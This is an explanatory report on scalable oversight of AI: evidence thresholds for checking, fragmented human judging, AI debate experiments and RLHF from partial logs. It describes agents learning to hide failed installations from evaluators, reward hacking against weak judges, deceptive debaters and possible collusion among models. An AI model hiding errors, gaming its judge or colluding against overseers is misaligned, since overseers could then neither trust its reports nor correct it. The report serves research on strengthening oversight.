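The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated risk of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20.

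The soundness theorem is that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything so far. The evidence is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets all of it every round. If the claim is false, each bet multiplies the money by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise loses it all, so the money never increases on average. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning $1 into $20 in such a game.

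The completeness theorem concerns true claims. Let a be a lower limit on the probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer. If K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold within the allowed rounds, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ᴷ. Neither theorem assumes that mistakes in different rounds are independent, but the limits must hold whatever happened earlier in the review. A reviewer's average success rate doesn't establish c, because a model could present accurate answers in a way that is hard to check.

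### The cost of more checks

Each extra check makes a false claim more likely to be caught, but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected by mistake. If a correct entry passes each check 99% of the time, a perfect ledger passes 59 checks only about 55% of the time. An overseer can reduce this problem by rechecking any entry that fails and rejecting the ledger only if that entry fails again. If errors in the two checks are independent, the perfect ledger then passes 99.4% of the time, while the ledger with 500 wrong entries still passes only about 5% of the time.

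In the conference example, random checks do badly. Ten sessions produce 100 requirements, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the organizer executes 90% of checks correctly. Reaching a threshold of 20 takes 332 passed checks, so an organizer with time for only 20 checks could never accept the schedule. If the organizer checks at random in only one round in five and follows up suspicions in the rest, the number rises to 1,663. It would be better to check all 100 requirements once, which shows whether the schedule meets them all if the organizer makes no mistakes.

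Small checks work better when each is likely to expose an error anywhere in the work. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two 20 × 20 matrices, both taking the same total effort. They assume the person can multiply the matrices directly without a mistake 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product might get through 6.2% of the time. Five rounds of Freivalds' test reduce this to 3.3%, while a correct product passes at least 91% of the time. Their targets were for wrong products to pass at most 5% of the time and correct ones at least 90% of the time. Four rounds would miss the first target, and six would miss the second.

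This advantage depends on how hard direct multiplication is for the person. If it were half as hard as Zhang and colleagues assume, the single large check would also meet both targets. They chose these figures for illustration and have not yet measured how reliably people do either kind of check.

### Simulations with two models

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model, the verifier, questions another, the prover. The verifier could accept the prover's answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part of the argument, and the prover could change its answer. The table shows how often the verifier accepted a first answer that the prover never changed. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions. Humanity's Last Exam is harder, and the researchers used 513 multiple-choice questions from it.

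| Questions | Prover and verifier | Correct first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
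| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

On the science questions, acceptance by Haiku or GPT-5.4-mini was a good sign that an answer was correct. The Gemini prover gave too few wrong answers to tell whether this held for its answers too. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims, and so challenged only the parts it partly understood.

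They then gave Sonnet the correct answer to each science question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

The theorems don't apply to these simulations, because the verifier used no evidence threshold and the chance that its questions would expose a wrong answer was unknown. Low error rates against two deceptive strategies also don't rule out a third that would work better.

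### Judges who each see a fragment

Some tasks are too long for one person to follow, and researchers have tried dividing them among people who each see only a fragment. In an experiment in autumn 2018, 103 volunteers worked in relay, each spending ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem before passing the code and notes to someone new to it. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total on 40 problems and solved four, although only 25 problems reached more than five people. One program passed through 41 people and still had an error in a single line. One volunteer recalled making the most progress when earlier volunteers had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The experiment had no proper comparison group, and the volunteers had little practice, so an experienced team might do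 much better.

Ought (2020), the research organization behind the relay, then asked people to judge fragments of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported each smaller claim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Judges who had not read the review each evaluated a single step. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if the smaller claims were true, and others estimated how likely a smaller claim was given its quotations. Ought accepted the main claim only if the judges' combined estimates were high enough at every step.

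The analysis covers 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the most favourable way of combining estimates, Ought accepted 10 true claims and one false one, so 69% of the verdicts were right. With simpler arguments, which put quotations directly under the main claim, 65% were right. However, Ought chose these ways of combining estimates after seeing the data. Two other ways gave 59% and 55% for the full arguments, hardly better than the 51% from rejecting every claim.

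The verdicts were unreliable partly because judges disagreed widely about the same step. A claim passed only if every step passed. This rule is the opposite of robust in Chen and colleagues' sense, since one wrong answer can change the verdict. The full arguments averaged about four steps. If judges wrongly fail a sound step 10% of the time, a true claim with four steps passes only 66% of the time.

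Other errors arose because the judges lacked context. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was too scattered through the review for the second expert to fit it into a short quotation. A review of a film about teenagers could have contained the same phrases, so the judges could not tell from what they saw whether the claim was true, and adding more judges would not have helped.

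Judges also overlooked missing evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine cases Ought examined in which a false claim got through. In one case, the smaller claims showed that a reviewer was glad a film had spread around the world, but not that the reviewer was glad its political message had spread. The second expert could not point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a quotation cannot show that something is absent. Ought proposed allowing rebuttals in the expert's own words, but did not test this. Its staff also chose claims that suited the format, so the results might have been worse for claims that suited it less.

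Later researchers have often had software check the fragments. Zhang and colleagues describe one method that splits a text into single facts and looks each up in a knowledge base, and another that breaks an informal proof into formal steps for a proof assistant. Software can check a date or a logical step with little context, but these methods don't determine how many checks must pass to justify accepting the whole. AI assistance has mixed effects on human judges. Model-written critiques help people find flaws they would otherwise miss, but in a fact-checking study, explanations from models made people faster and also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

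In Zhang and colleagues' model, dividing a task helps only if the small checks are easy enough to make up for less effort going into each one and the extra chances of a mistake. The checks are unlikely to be that easy for a claim like the one about the activists, because a judge who needs most of the review to understand one quotation might as well read all of it.

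## Debate about a text the judge cannot read

Ought's judges went wrong when a short quotation was misleading and the opposing expert could reply only with more quotations. In a debate, the opponent can also explain why the quotation is misleading. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In many debate experiments since then, researchers have hidden a text from the judge.

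### The experiment

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave a judge a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and the judge never saw them. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one answer, assigned at random. They wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including at most 250 of quotation. Software marked the quotations as genuine, so the judge knew they appeared word for word in the story.

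After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round. The judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t the number of times the judge continued the debate. A judge who stays at 50% and stops at once scores −1, and one who puts 90% on the correct answer scores −0.15. Another round costs about as much as the judge gains by moving from 90% to 93%, so it makes sense to stop when the debaters have little left to add. Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer.

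Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser who has read the story defends one answer and the judge asks questions. That answer is wrong half the time. The adviser may write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge can see as much text per round as in a debate. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept an answer from one AI model is in much the same position as this judge.

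### Answering a misleading quotation

Suppose the story is set in an undersea station, and the question is why its doctor, Imrie, cut the radio link. The correct answer is that she wanted to protect the crew, and the wrong one is that she wanted to stop them from calling for help. The debater for the wrong answer quotes the sentence "She tore out the cable before anyone could call the surface." The quotation, which the software confirms is genuine, seems to settle the question.

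The rival replies with a passage from four pages earlier: "The voice on the radio had told two crews to open their hatches. Both had drowned." This gives Imrie a good reason to silence the radio. The torn cable fits either answer, but the drowned crews are hard to explain if she meant harm. Her accuser might say that Imrie only imagined the voice. The software can't settle that, because it checks only whether the quoted words appear in the story, not whether they are true within it. But if the story also mentions that three engineers heard the voice on a recording, the rival can quote that too.

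A single adviser defending the wrong answer would have shown only the torn cable. The judge could have asked about other motives, but the adviser could have replied with another accurate but unhelpful quotation. The rival has read the same story, so she knows which passage is missing, and she wins by showing it.

Without verified quotations, Imrie's accuser could invent a scene in which she confesses, and the rival could only deny that the scene exists. The judge would see the same exchange if the scene were real and the rival were lying, so the judge's view would not be sufficient to tell who was lying. Verification lets the judge tell, because only a debater with a real passage can show one. This works if the honest debater finds a passage that would make little sense under the other answer, the passage fits within the limit, and the judge understands it.

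The limit on quotations stops the debaters from showing the judge the whole story. They could reveal about 1.8% of an average story per round, and debates between people revealed 3.5% in total. An overseer with thousands of cases needs a similar reduction in reading. But the limit also means that an honest debater can lose by choosing the wrong passages to quote.

### Results with human and AI judges

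Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, and also tested GPT-4 as a debater. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories and questions from the same collection but only AI debaters. Its main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument so that a model could pick the most persuasive. The table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly, with the GPT-4-Turbo results taken from Khan and colleagues.

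| Debaters and advisers | Judges | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Michael and colleagues did not separately test judges without help, but in 91% of debates the judge started with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer, which is close to guessing. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge that could read the story got 92.5% right. Debate therefore closed more than half of the gap between guessing and reading the story for AI judges.

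Human advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with a human adviser, the adviser was hiding key evidence and the judge failed to draw it out. When judges of human debates made mistakes, the honest debater had left important evidence unused in 46% of cases, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. This helps to explain why debate gave no advantage with GPT-4.

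When Khan and colleagues selected arguments for persuasiveness, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people as debaters and advisers had the same two effects in the earlier experiment. This matters because training a model on a judge's approval also selects for persuasiveness.

Human judges' confidence also helped indicate which verdicts were correct. Khan and colleagues found that judges were at least 75% confident in their debate verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. An overseer could accept such verdicts and read the text in the other cases.

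### Missing text and missing skill

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when the judge has the same material as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated nine sets of questions, and four AI models of different strength acted as judges. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the others, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, nothing was hidden, and a weaker judge lacked only skill or knowledge.

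When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with a debate than with a single adviser or no help. All the judges, including Gemma, did better still when given the article. When nothing was hidden, debate still beat a single adviser on the text-only questions, but its advantage over no help mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone. For Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference could have been chance, and both Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate.

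Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other debater's argument. A quotation can supply a missing fact, but a judge who can't follow a step of logic may not recognize a correct objection to that step.

These comparisons make a single adviser look worse than it might be in practice, because the researchers made it defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. When the article was hidden from the judge, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be just as accurate but would never catch a mistake. Judges were more accurate overall with this adviser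 than in a debate where one side chose its answer, but they were much better at noticing a wrong choice in the debate. Which arrangement is better depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each missed error does.

### Debate in 2026 with nothing hidden

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgments from people on questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Judges chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

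Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The rise after debate is partly due to the low starting point, since a person who gave up a wrong belief and guessed would be right half the time. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate had also done better than a single adviser in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), whose judges held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19.

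Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other models changed little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, while most of the human judges had not encountered them. If so, the human judges resembled the judges who could not see the story, even though nobody had hidden anything from them.

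*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debate as a source of reward labels, which mark answers as correct or incorrect and which developers use to train models. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Neither role required the model to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then labelled the solution. In the comparison condition, the judge received arguments only from the solution's author.

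They tested five pairs of models and measured macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised it by 14.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge and by 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. The gain for the largest Qwen model was 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions. Debate made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Where it helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. This is valuable in training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it.

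Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairs that gained and those that did not. In the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if the critic named an input on which a program would fail, the judge could work through the program with that input. In a sample of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic and in 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but developers can test for both conditions before they rely on debate.

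A model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so better labels don't guarantee a better model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers when there was no critic. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate throughout training and raised the model's peak accuracy. The researchers warn that without constraints on the players, the critic can learn to exploit the judge instead.

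Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, doubt that hiding a text is a good test of how people will supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, arguing that a judge who lacks information is a poor substitute for one who lacks ability. In their method, two AI advisers look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either can change its answer. On difficult expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. However, the method assumes that the advisers are honest, and if both agree on a wrong answer, the judge hears no objection to it.

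The objection is fair when the AI being judged is a superhuman mathematician, but hiding the text from the judge is a good model of the situation of an overseer who has not read an agent's files. That person may be able to understand the decisive sentence once someone shows it to them.

### Steering a judge with accurate evidence

A debate can lead the judge to a correct verdict and still change what the judge believes about something else. Suppose a debater has to show that a builder's estimate is reasonable and can choose among ten true facts that support it. It could pick three that also make a competing builder look careless. The verdict would be correct, but the judge might avoid the competitor in future. An opposing debater who wants to win has little reason to object, because how the competitor looks doesn't affect who wins.

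*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this mathematically. In the form of debate it studies, one side breaks a computation into steps and reports a probability for each. The other side can challenge a report, which the judge then checks by sampling. Because samples are noisy, the judge has to tolerate small errors. A debater can therefore report every probability slightly too high if some unrelated hypothesis is true, or slightly too low if it is false, and still win.

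Each report reveals very little about the hypothesis, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. It also grows with the square of the shading, so halving the shading cuts the information to a quarter. Holland and colleagues limit the shading by letting the other side test for errors that persist in the same direction over many rounds, but this gives the judge more work.

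The analysis measures the information in the transcript, not its effect on a person's beliefs. An overseer that answers only "allow" or "block" and keeps no memory of the arguments would be hard to influence this way. A manager who reads debates every day and decides which suppliers to use would be easier to influence.

### Do the quotations give away the answer?

Judges might succeed because the quotations contain the answer, while the arguments add nothing. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not use verified quotations, and it was highest when they could only quote, because any freedom to argue helped the debater with the wrong answer. Longer exchanges did not help much either. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, nearly all of the gain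 came from the critic's opening statement.

But quotations alone do not explain debate's advantage over a single adviser, who could also quote the story. Human advisers revealed more of the story than human debaters did, 5.8% against 3.5%, yet their judges were less accurate. Debate probably helped because someone on each side was choosing the evidence. Michael and colleagues also chose questions that needed more than one or two sentences of context, so that a single quotation would rarely be enough.

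A short quotation that gives away the answer helps an overseer who lacks a fact. The objection is stronger against treating these results as evidence that debate will help a judge follow difficult reasoning. The weaker results when nothing is hidden from the judge support that objection.

### Facts that no passage states

Some answers depend on what a text leaves out. No quotation can show that Imrie never warned the crew, but if she did, a rival who has read the story can quote the warning. If the rival has every reason to look for such a passage and produces none, the judge has some evidence that none exists. Michael and colleagues argue that debaters needed fewer quotations than advisers did because a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent fails to refute it.

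Debate doesn't work as well when the evidence is spread thinly through the text. Whether a narrator is unreliable may depend on forty small inconsistencies, none of which is convincing alone. Both sides can show the judge a few sentences, but the judge can't tell whether they are typical. Letting the judge see randomly chosen passages would help, though none of these experiments tested it. The stories were also short enough for a debater to read in full. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for a question that draws on a whole scientific literature.

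### Mistakes that both debaters share

If neither debater notices the decisive passage, the judge will never see it. This is more likely when both debaters are copies of one model. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where the critic was the same model as the author, the critic mostly erred by failing to object to a wrong solution. Judges who relied on the critic made the same errors. Adding judges does not help if they share a weakness. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from using seven copies of an AI judge instead of three.

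Assigning opposite answers ensures that one model looks for evidence for each answer, even if both models favour the same one. But in the story experiments, one of the two answers was always correct. If both answers are wrong, the debate won't reveal the right one. Using different models as debaters might reduce shared mistakes, but one model could then win only because it is more persuasive.

The debaters might also cooperate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often oversight would succeed if the overseen AI were 400 points stronger than the overseer on a chess-style rating scale, a lead that means winning about ten games in eleven. The estimate is 51.7% for debate and 9–14% for three other methods. The debate figure assumes that the debaters compete, and the paper notes that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.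 Rewarding only the winner removes one reason to cooperate, but it may not be enough if both debaters want something that a wrong verdict would give them.

### Observations with no second witness

Both debaters in these experiments can reread the story at any time, but an AI agent often acts on something that nobody else saw. Suppose an agent books an expensive flight and reports that it did so because the cheaper one was sold out. If the airline's page shows different fares an hour later, a second AI that checks it then can't tell whether the agent lied or the page changed.

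The company can solve this by having software outside the agent's control save each page as it arrives. A second model can then read the saved pages and argue against the booking, and the software can check both sides' quotations against them. The second model should also be free to search beyond those pages. An agent trying to book the expensive flight could have avoided opening the page with the cheaper one, and the second model would then find nothing to quote in the saved pages.

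If the agent learned about the flight in an unrecorded phone call, there is no text to check. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell that it was false. A rival might find a contradiction in the agent's account of the call, but not if the agent lied carefully.

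## Training an agent from the logs it leaves

Developers often train agents on people's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an evaluator compares pairs of runs and picks the better one. The standard model assumes that each run s has a value to the evaluator, called its *return* G(s), which adds up the rewards for everything that happened in it. The evaluator prefers s to s′ with probability

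σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better run. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and train the agent to score well on it. With enough choices, they can work out the difference in return between any two runs, and so every return up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same number to every return leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

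Lang and colleagues change one assumption by having the evaluator compare logs without ever seeing the full runs. The evaluator reads a log, assigns a probability to each run that might have produced it, and values the log at the average return of those runs, weighted by those probabilities. The developers still use the ordinary method, which assumes the evaluator saw everything. The reward model therefore learns how good each run looks to the evaluator, written G_obs(s), and the agent learns to make its runs look good.

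### Hiding a failed installation

Suppose an agent installs a graphics-card driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The agent earns 1 point for the driver and 10 points for a working copy of CUDA, but loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails. It can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A failure then leaves nothing in the log, and the agent loses 6 points instead of 5 because the user dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones. A success leaves the same message in the log whether or not the agent adds the instruction.

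If the log shows the driver but nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the driver, for a return of 1, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error, for a return of −5. An evaluator who gives a hidden failure probability h values this quiet log at

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5) = 1 − 6h.

A visible failure has a return of −4 and a hidden one has a return of 1 − 6h, so hiding a failure gives a higher return whenever h is below 5/6. The table gives average returns when CUDA installs successfully half the time.

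| What the agent does | True return | How it looks if h = 50% | How it looks if h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Even an evaluator who thinks a quiet log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure still trains the agent to hide errors. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents under varying levels of evaluator suspicion and penalties for hiding, the agents switched between hiding errors and leaving them visible where the formula predicts.

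More suspicion can also do harm. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver, because trying openly has an average return of −2.5. But stopping leaves a quiet log, which an evaluator with 90% suspicion values at −4.4, so the agent learns to try openly anyway to show that it isn't hiding an attempt. A more trusting evaluator would not solve the problem, because a hidden attempt always looks better than stopping. It leaves a success message if it works and the same quiet log as stopping if it fails.

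### Long logs for a suspicious evaluator

In another example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy is worth 5 points, and a failed attempt loses 1. The installer reports failures but not successes, unless the agent asks for a detailed log, for which the evaluator deducts a point. A quiet log, one that mentions only Python, could mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent never tried. The next table again assumes that half of all attempts succeed. It leaves out the value of Python, which is the same in every row. "Trust" is the probability the evaluator gives to a successful NumPy installation after reading a quiet log.

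| What the agent does | True return | How it looks with 10% trust | How it looks with 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Tries NumPy with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Tries NumPy with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With 10% trust, the agent learns to produce long logs that nobody wants. At 30% it switches to stopping after Python, and it still does this at 90%, getting credit for NumPy anyway. The evaluator wants the agent to try NumPy with the default log, but the agent doesn't learn to do this at any level of trust, because stopping always leaves a quiet log and never risks a visible failure.

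An evaluator who knew the agent's *policy* (its rule for choosing actions) exactly could avoid these mistakes. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator also reasons perfectly, the evaluator's estimates of the policy's value are correct on average. But the evaluator would have to track every change to the policy during training, and someone who knew that much could work out the policy's value without reading any logs.

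### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe these failures in general, Lang and colleagues define two errors for each run:

overestimation E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
underestimation E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with the best policy, if it looks better and the evaluator overestimates it more on average. It shows *overjustification* if it is worse and the evaluator underestimates it less. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead. The agent that hides CUDA errors shows deceptive inflation. The agent that produces long logs shows overjustification, because it corrects the evaluator's pessimism but loses more than the correction is worth. A PhD student does much the same by spending a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

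The main theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same log. Suppose that ordinary RLHF arrives at a policy that looks best but isn't, and that the truly best policy doesn't look equally good. The trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. Let J(π) be the average true return of policy π, J_obs(π) the average return it appears to have, and Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) its average errors. For every policy,

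Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Moving from the best policy to the trained one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side of the equation increases. The left-hand side must increase too, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. In the CUDA example with 50% suspicion, J falls from 3.5 to 3 and J_obs rises from 3.5 to 4.5, and the whole gap of 1.5 is overestimation. When trust is 90%, the agent that stops after Python shows both failures, because the evaluator had slightly underestimated the default installation.

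The theorem describes the best-looking policy after unlimited comparisons, and real training may not get that far. The formula for the evaluator's choices is also a simplification, but Lang and colleagues consider it optimistic and expect problems at least as bad in practice.

### Working backwards from the evaluator's beliefs

Developers who know what the evaluator believes can sometimes correct the errors that come from judging an agent by its logs. Suppose an agent can take action a, worth −1, or action b, worth 2. A noisy log indicates one of them, and the evaluator assigns a 2/3 probability to the log being right. A log that indicates a then looks worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0, and a log that indicates b looks worth 1. The evaluator's choices reveal this gap of 1. A learning algorithm given the evaluator's beliefs can calculate that the gap between the logs is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of the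 gap between the actions, and so recover the true difference of 3.

This fails if two of three actions, a and c, always leave the same log. Suppose the evaluator thinks they are equally likely. If a is worth −4 and c is worth 6, the shared log looks worth 1. It would also look worth 1 if the values were swapped. The evaluator would make the same choices in both cases, so no amount of feedback can show which action is good.

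The general condition uses a matrix B of the evaluator's beliefs about which run produced each log, with a row for each log and a column for each run. If G lists the returns of the runs, BG lists how good each log looks to the evaluator, and the evaluator's choices determine BG up to a constant. Adding G′ to G changes none of these choices if BG′ = 0. The set of all such G′ is the *kernel* of B, written ker B, and it includes (10, 0, −10) in the example with three actions.

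Not every list of returns is possible, however, because returns are sums of rewards. Let R give the reward for each state that a run can pass through, such as "driver installed", and let Γ be the matrix that adds these rewards up for each run, so that G = ΓR. The set of returns that some R can produce is the *image* of Γ, written im Γ. Lang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs is enough to recover the true returns, up to a constant, exactly when

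ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

Any change to the rewards that alters the return of some run must also alter how good some log looks. The rank condition for sensors is similar, but it involves measurements instead of beliefs.

The NumPy example meets the condition. Stopping after Python looks the same as installing NumPy with the default log, but we can work out the value of stopping from other runs. The value of Python is the difference between runs where the agent installs Python and then visibly fails and runs where it tries NumPy without Python and visibly fails. If trust is 10% and a quiet log looks 0.5 points better than Python alone, those 0.5 points must be 10% of NumPy's value, so NumPy is worth 5 points.

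The CUDA example doesn't meet the condition. A successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent was discarding errors, and no other run shows the value of either kind of success. If the evaluator thinks the two kinds are equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits the feedback no better than 0 for success without discarding errors and 20 for success while discarding them. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would train the agent to discard errors every time.

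Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four small experiments with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief after a quiet log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that uses the beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Shows errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | Stops after the driver | Stops after the driver |
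| NumPy, 50% | 90% installed | Stops after Python | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% installed | Long log | Default log | Default log |

Using the beliefs produced the best policy in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the CUDA example to luck, because the true returns were ambiguous there too.

Nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs exactly. When there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns, but how small they must be depends on how informative the logs are. In the example with two actions, if the learner's estimate of the evaluator's confidence is one percentage point too high, it calculates a difference of 2.8 instead of the true 3. If the evaluator were only 51% sure which action the agent took, the same error would give 1.5.

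### What the log has to show

Changing the logs is simpler. In the NumPy example, the installer could add one short line after each success. Stopping would then appear to be worth 0, the default installation 2 and the long log 1.5, which are their true values. In the CUDA example, software outside the agent's control could record every command and whether it succeeded. The evaluator would then detect hidden failures, and trying CUDA openly would look better than hiding errors, however suspicious the evaluator was.

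The log is a sufficient view as long as runs with different returns produce different logs. A successful CUDA installation has the same return whether or not errors were discarded, so both cases can share one message. If the log is sufficient, an evaluator who considers only the runs that could have produced it will value it correctly, and ordinary RLHF works.

Working backwards from the evaluator's beliefs can make things worse in that situation. Lang and colleagues describe a choice among three actions. Two are equally good and leave the same log, and the third is better and leaves a different one. Ordinary RLHF picks the third. A learner that allows for the evaluator's uncertainty could conclude that one of the two actions with the same log is excellent and the other terrible, since only their average affects the feedback. Developers should therefore improve the log first, and model beliefs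 only where important differences still can't be recorded.

It also matters who writes the log. In both examples, ordinary software writes it and the agent only chooses commands, but choosing commands was enough to let the agent hide a failure. Lang and colleagues leave out the harder case in which the agent itself reports the outcome, as when an AI managing someone's savings tells them that the savings are growing. Training on such reports would reward the agent for reporting success after a failure.

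### Beliefs about features

Evaluators of a complex task can't assign a probability to every possible run. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that people judge a run by its features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security hole, and add up how much they like or dislike each one.

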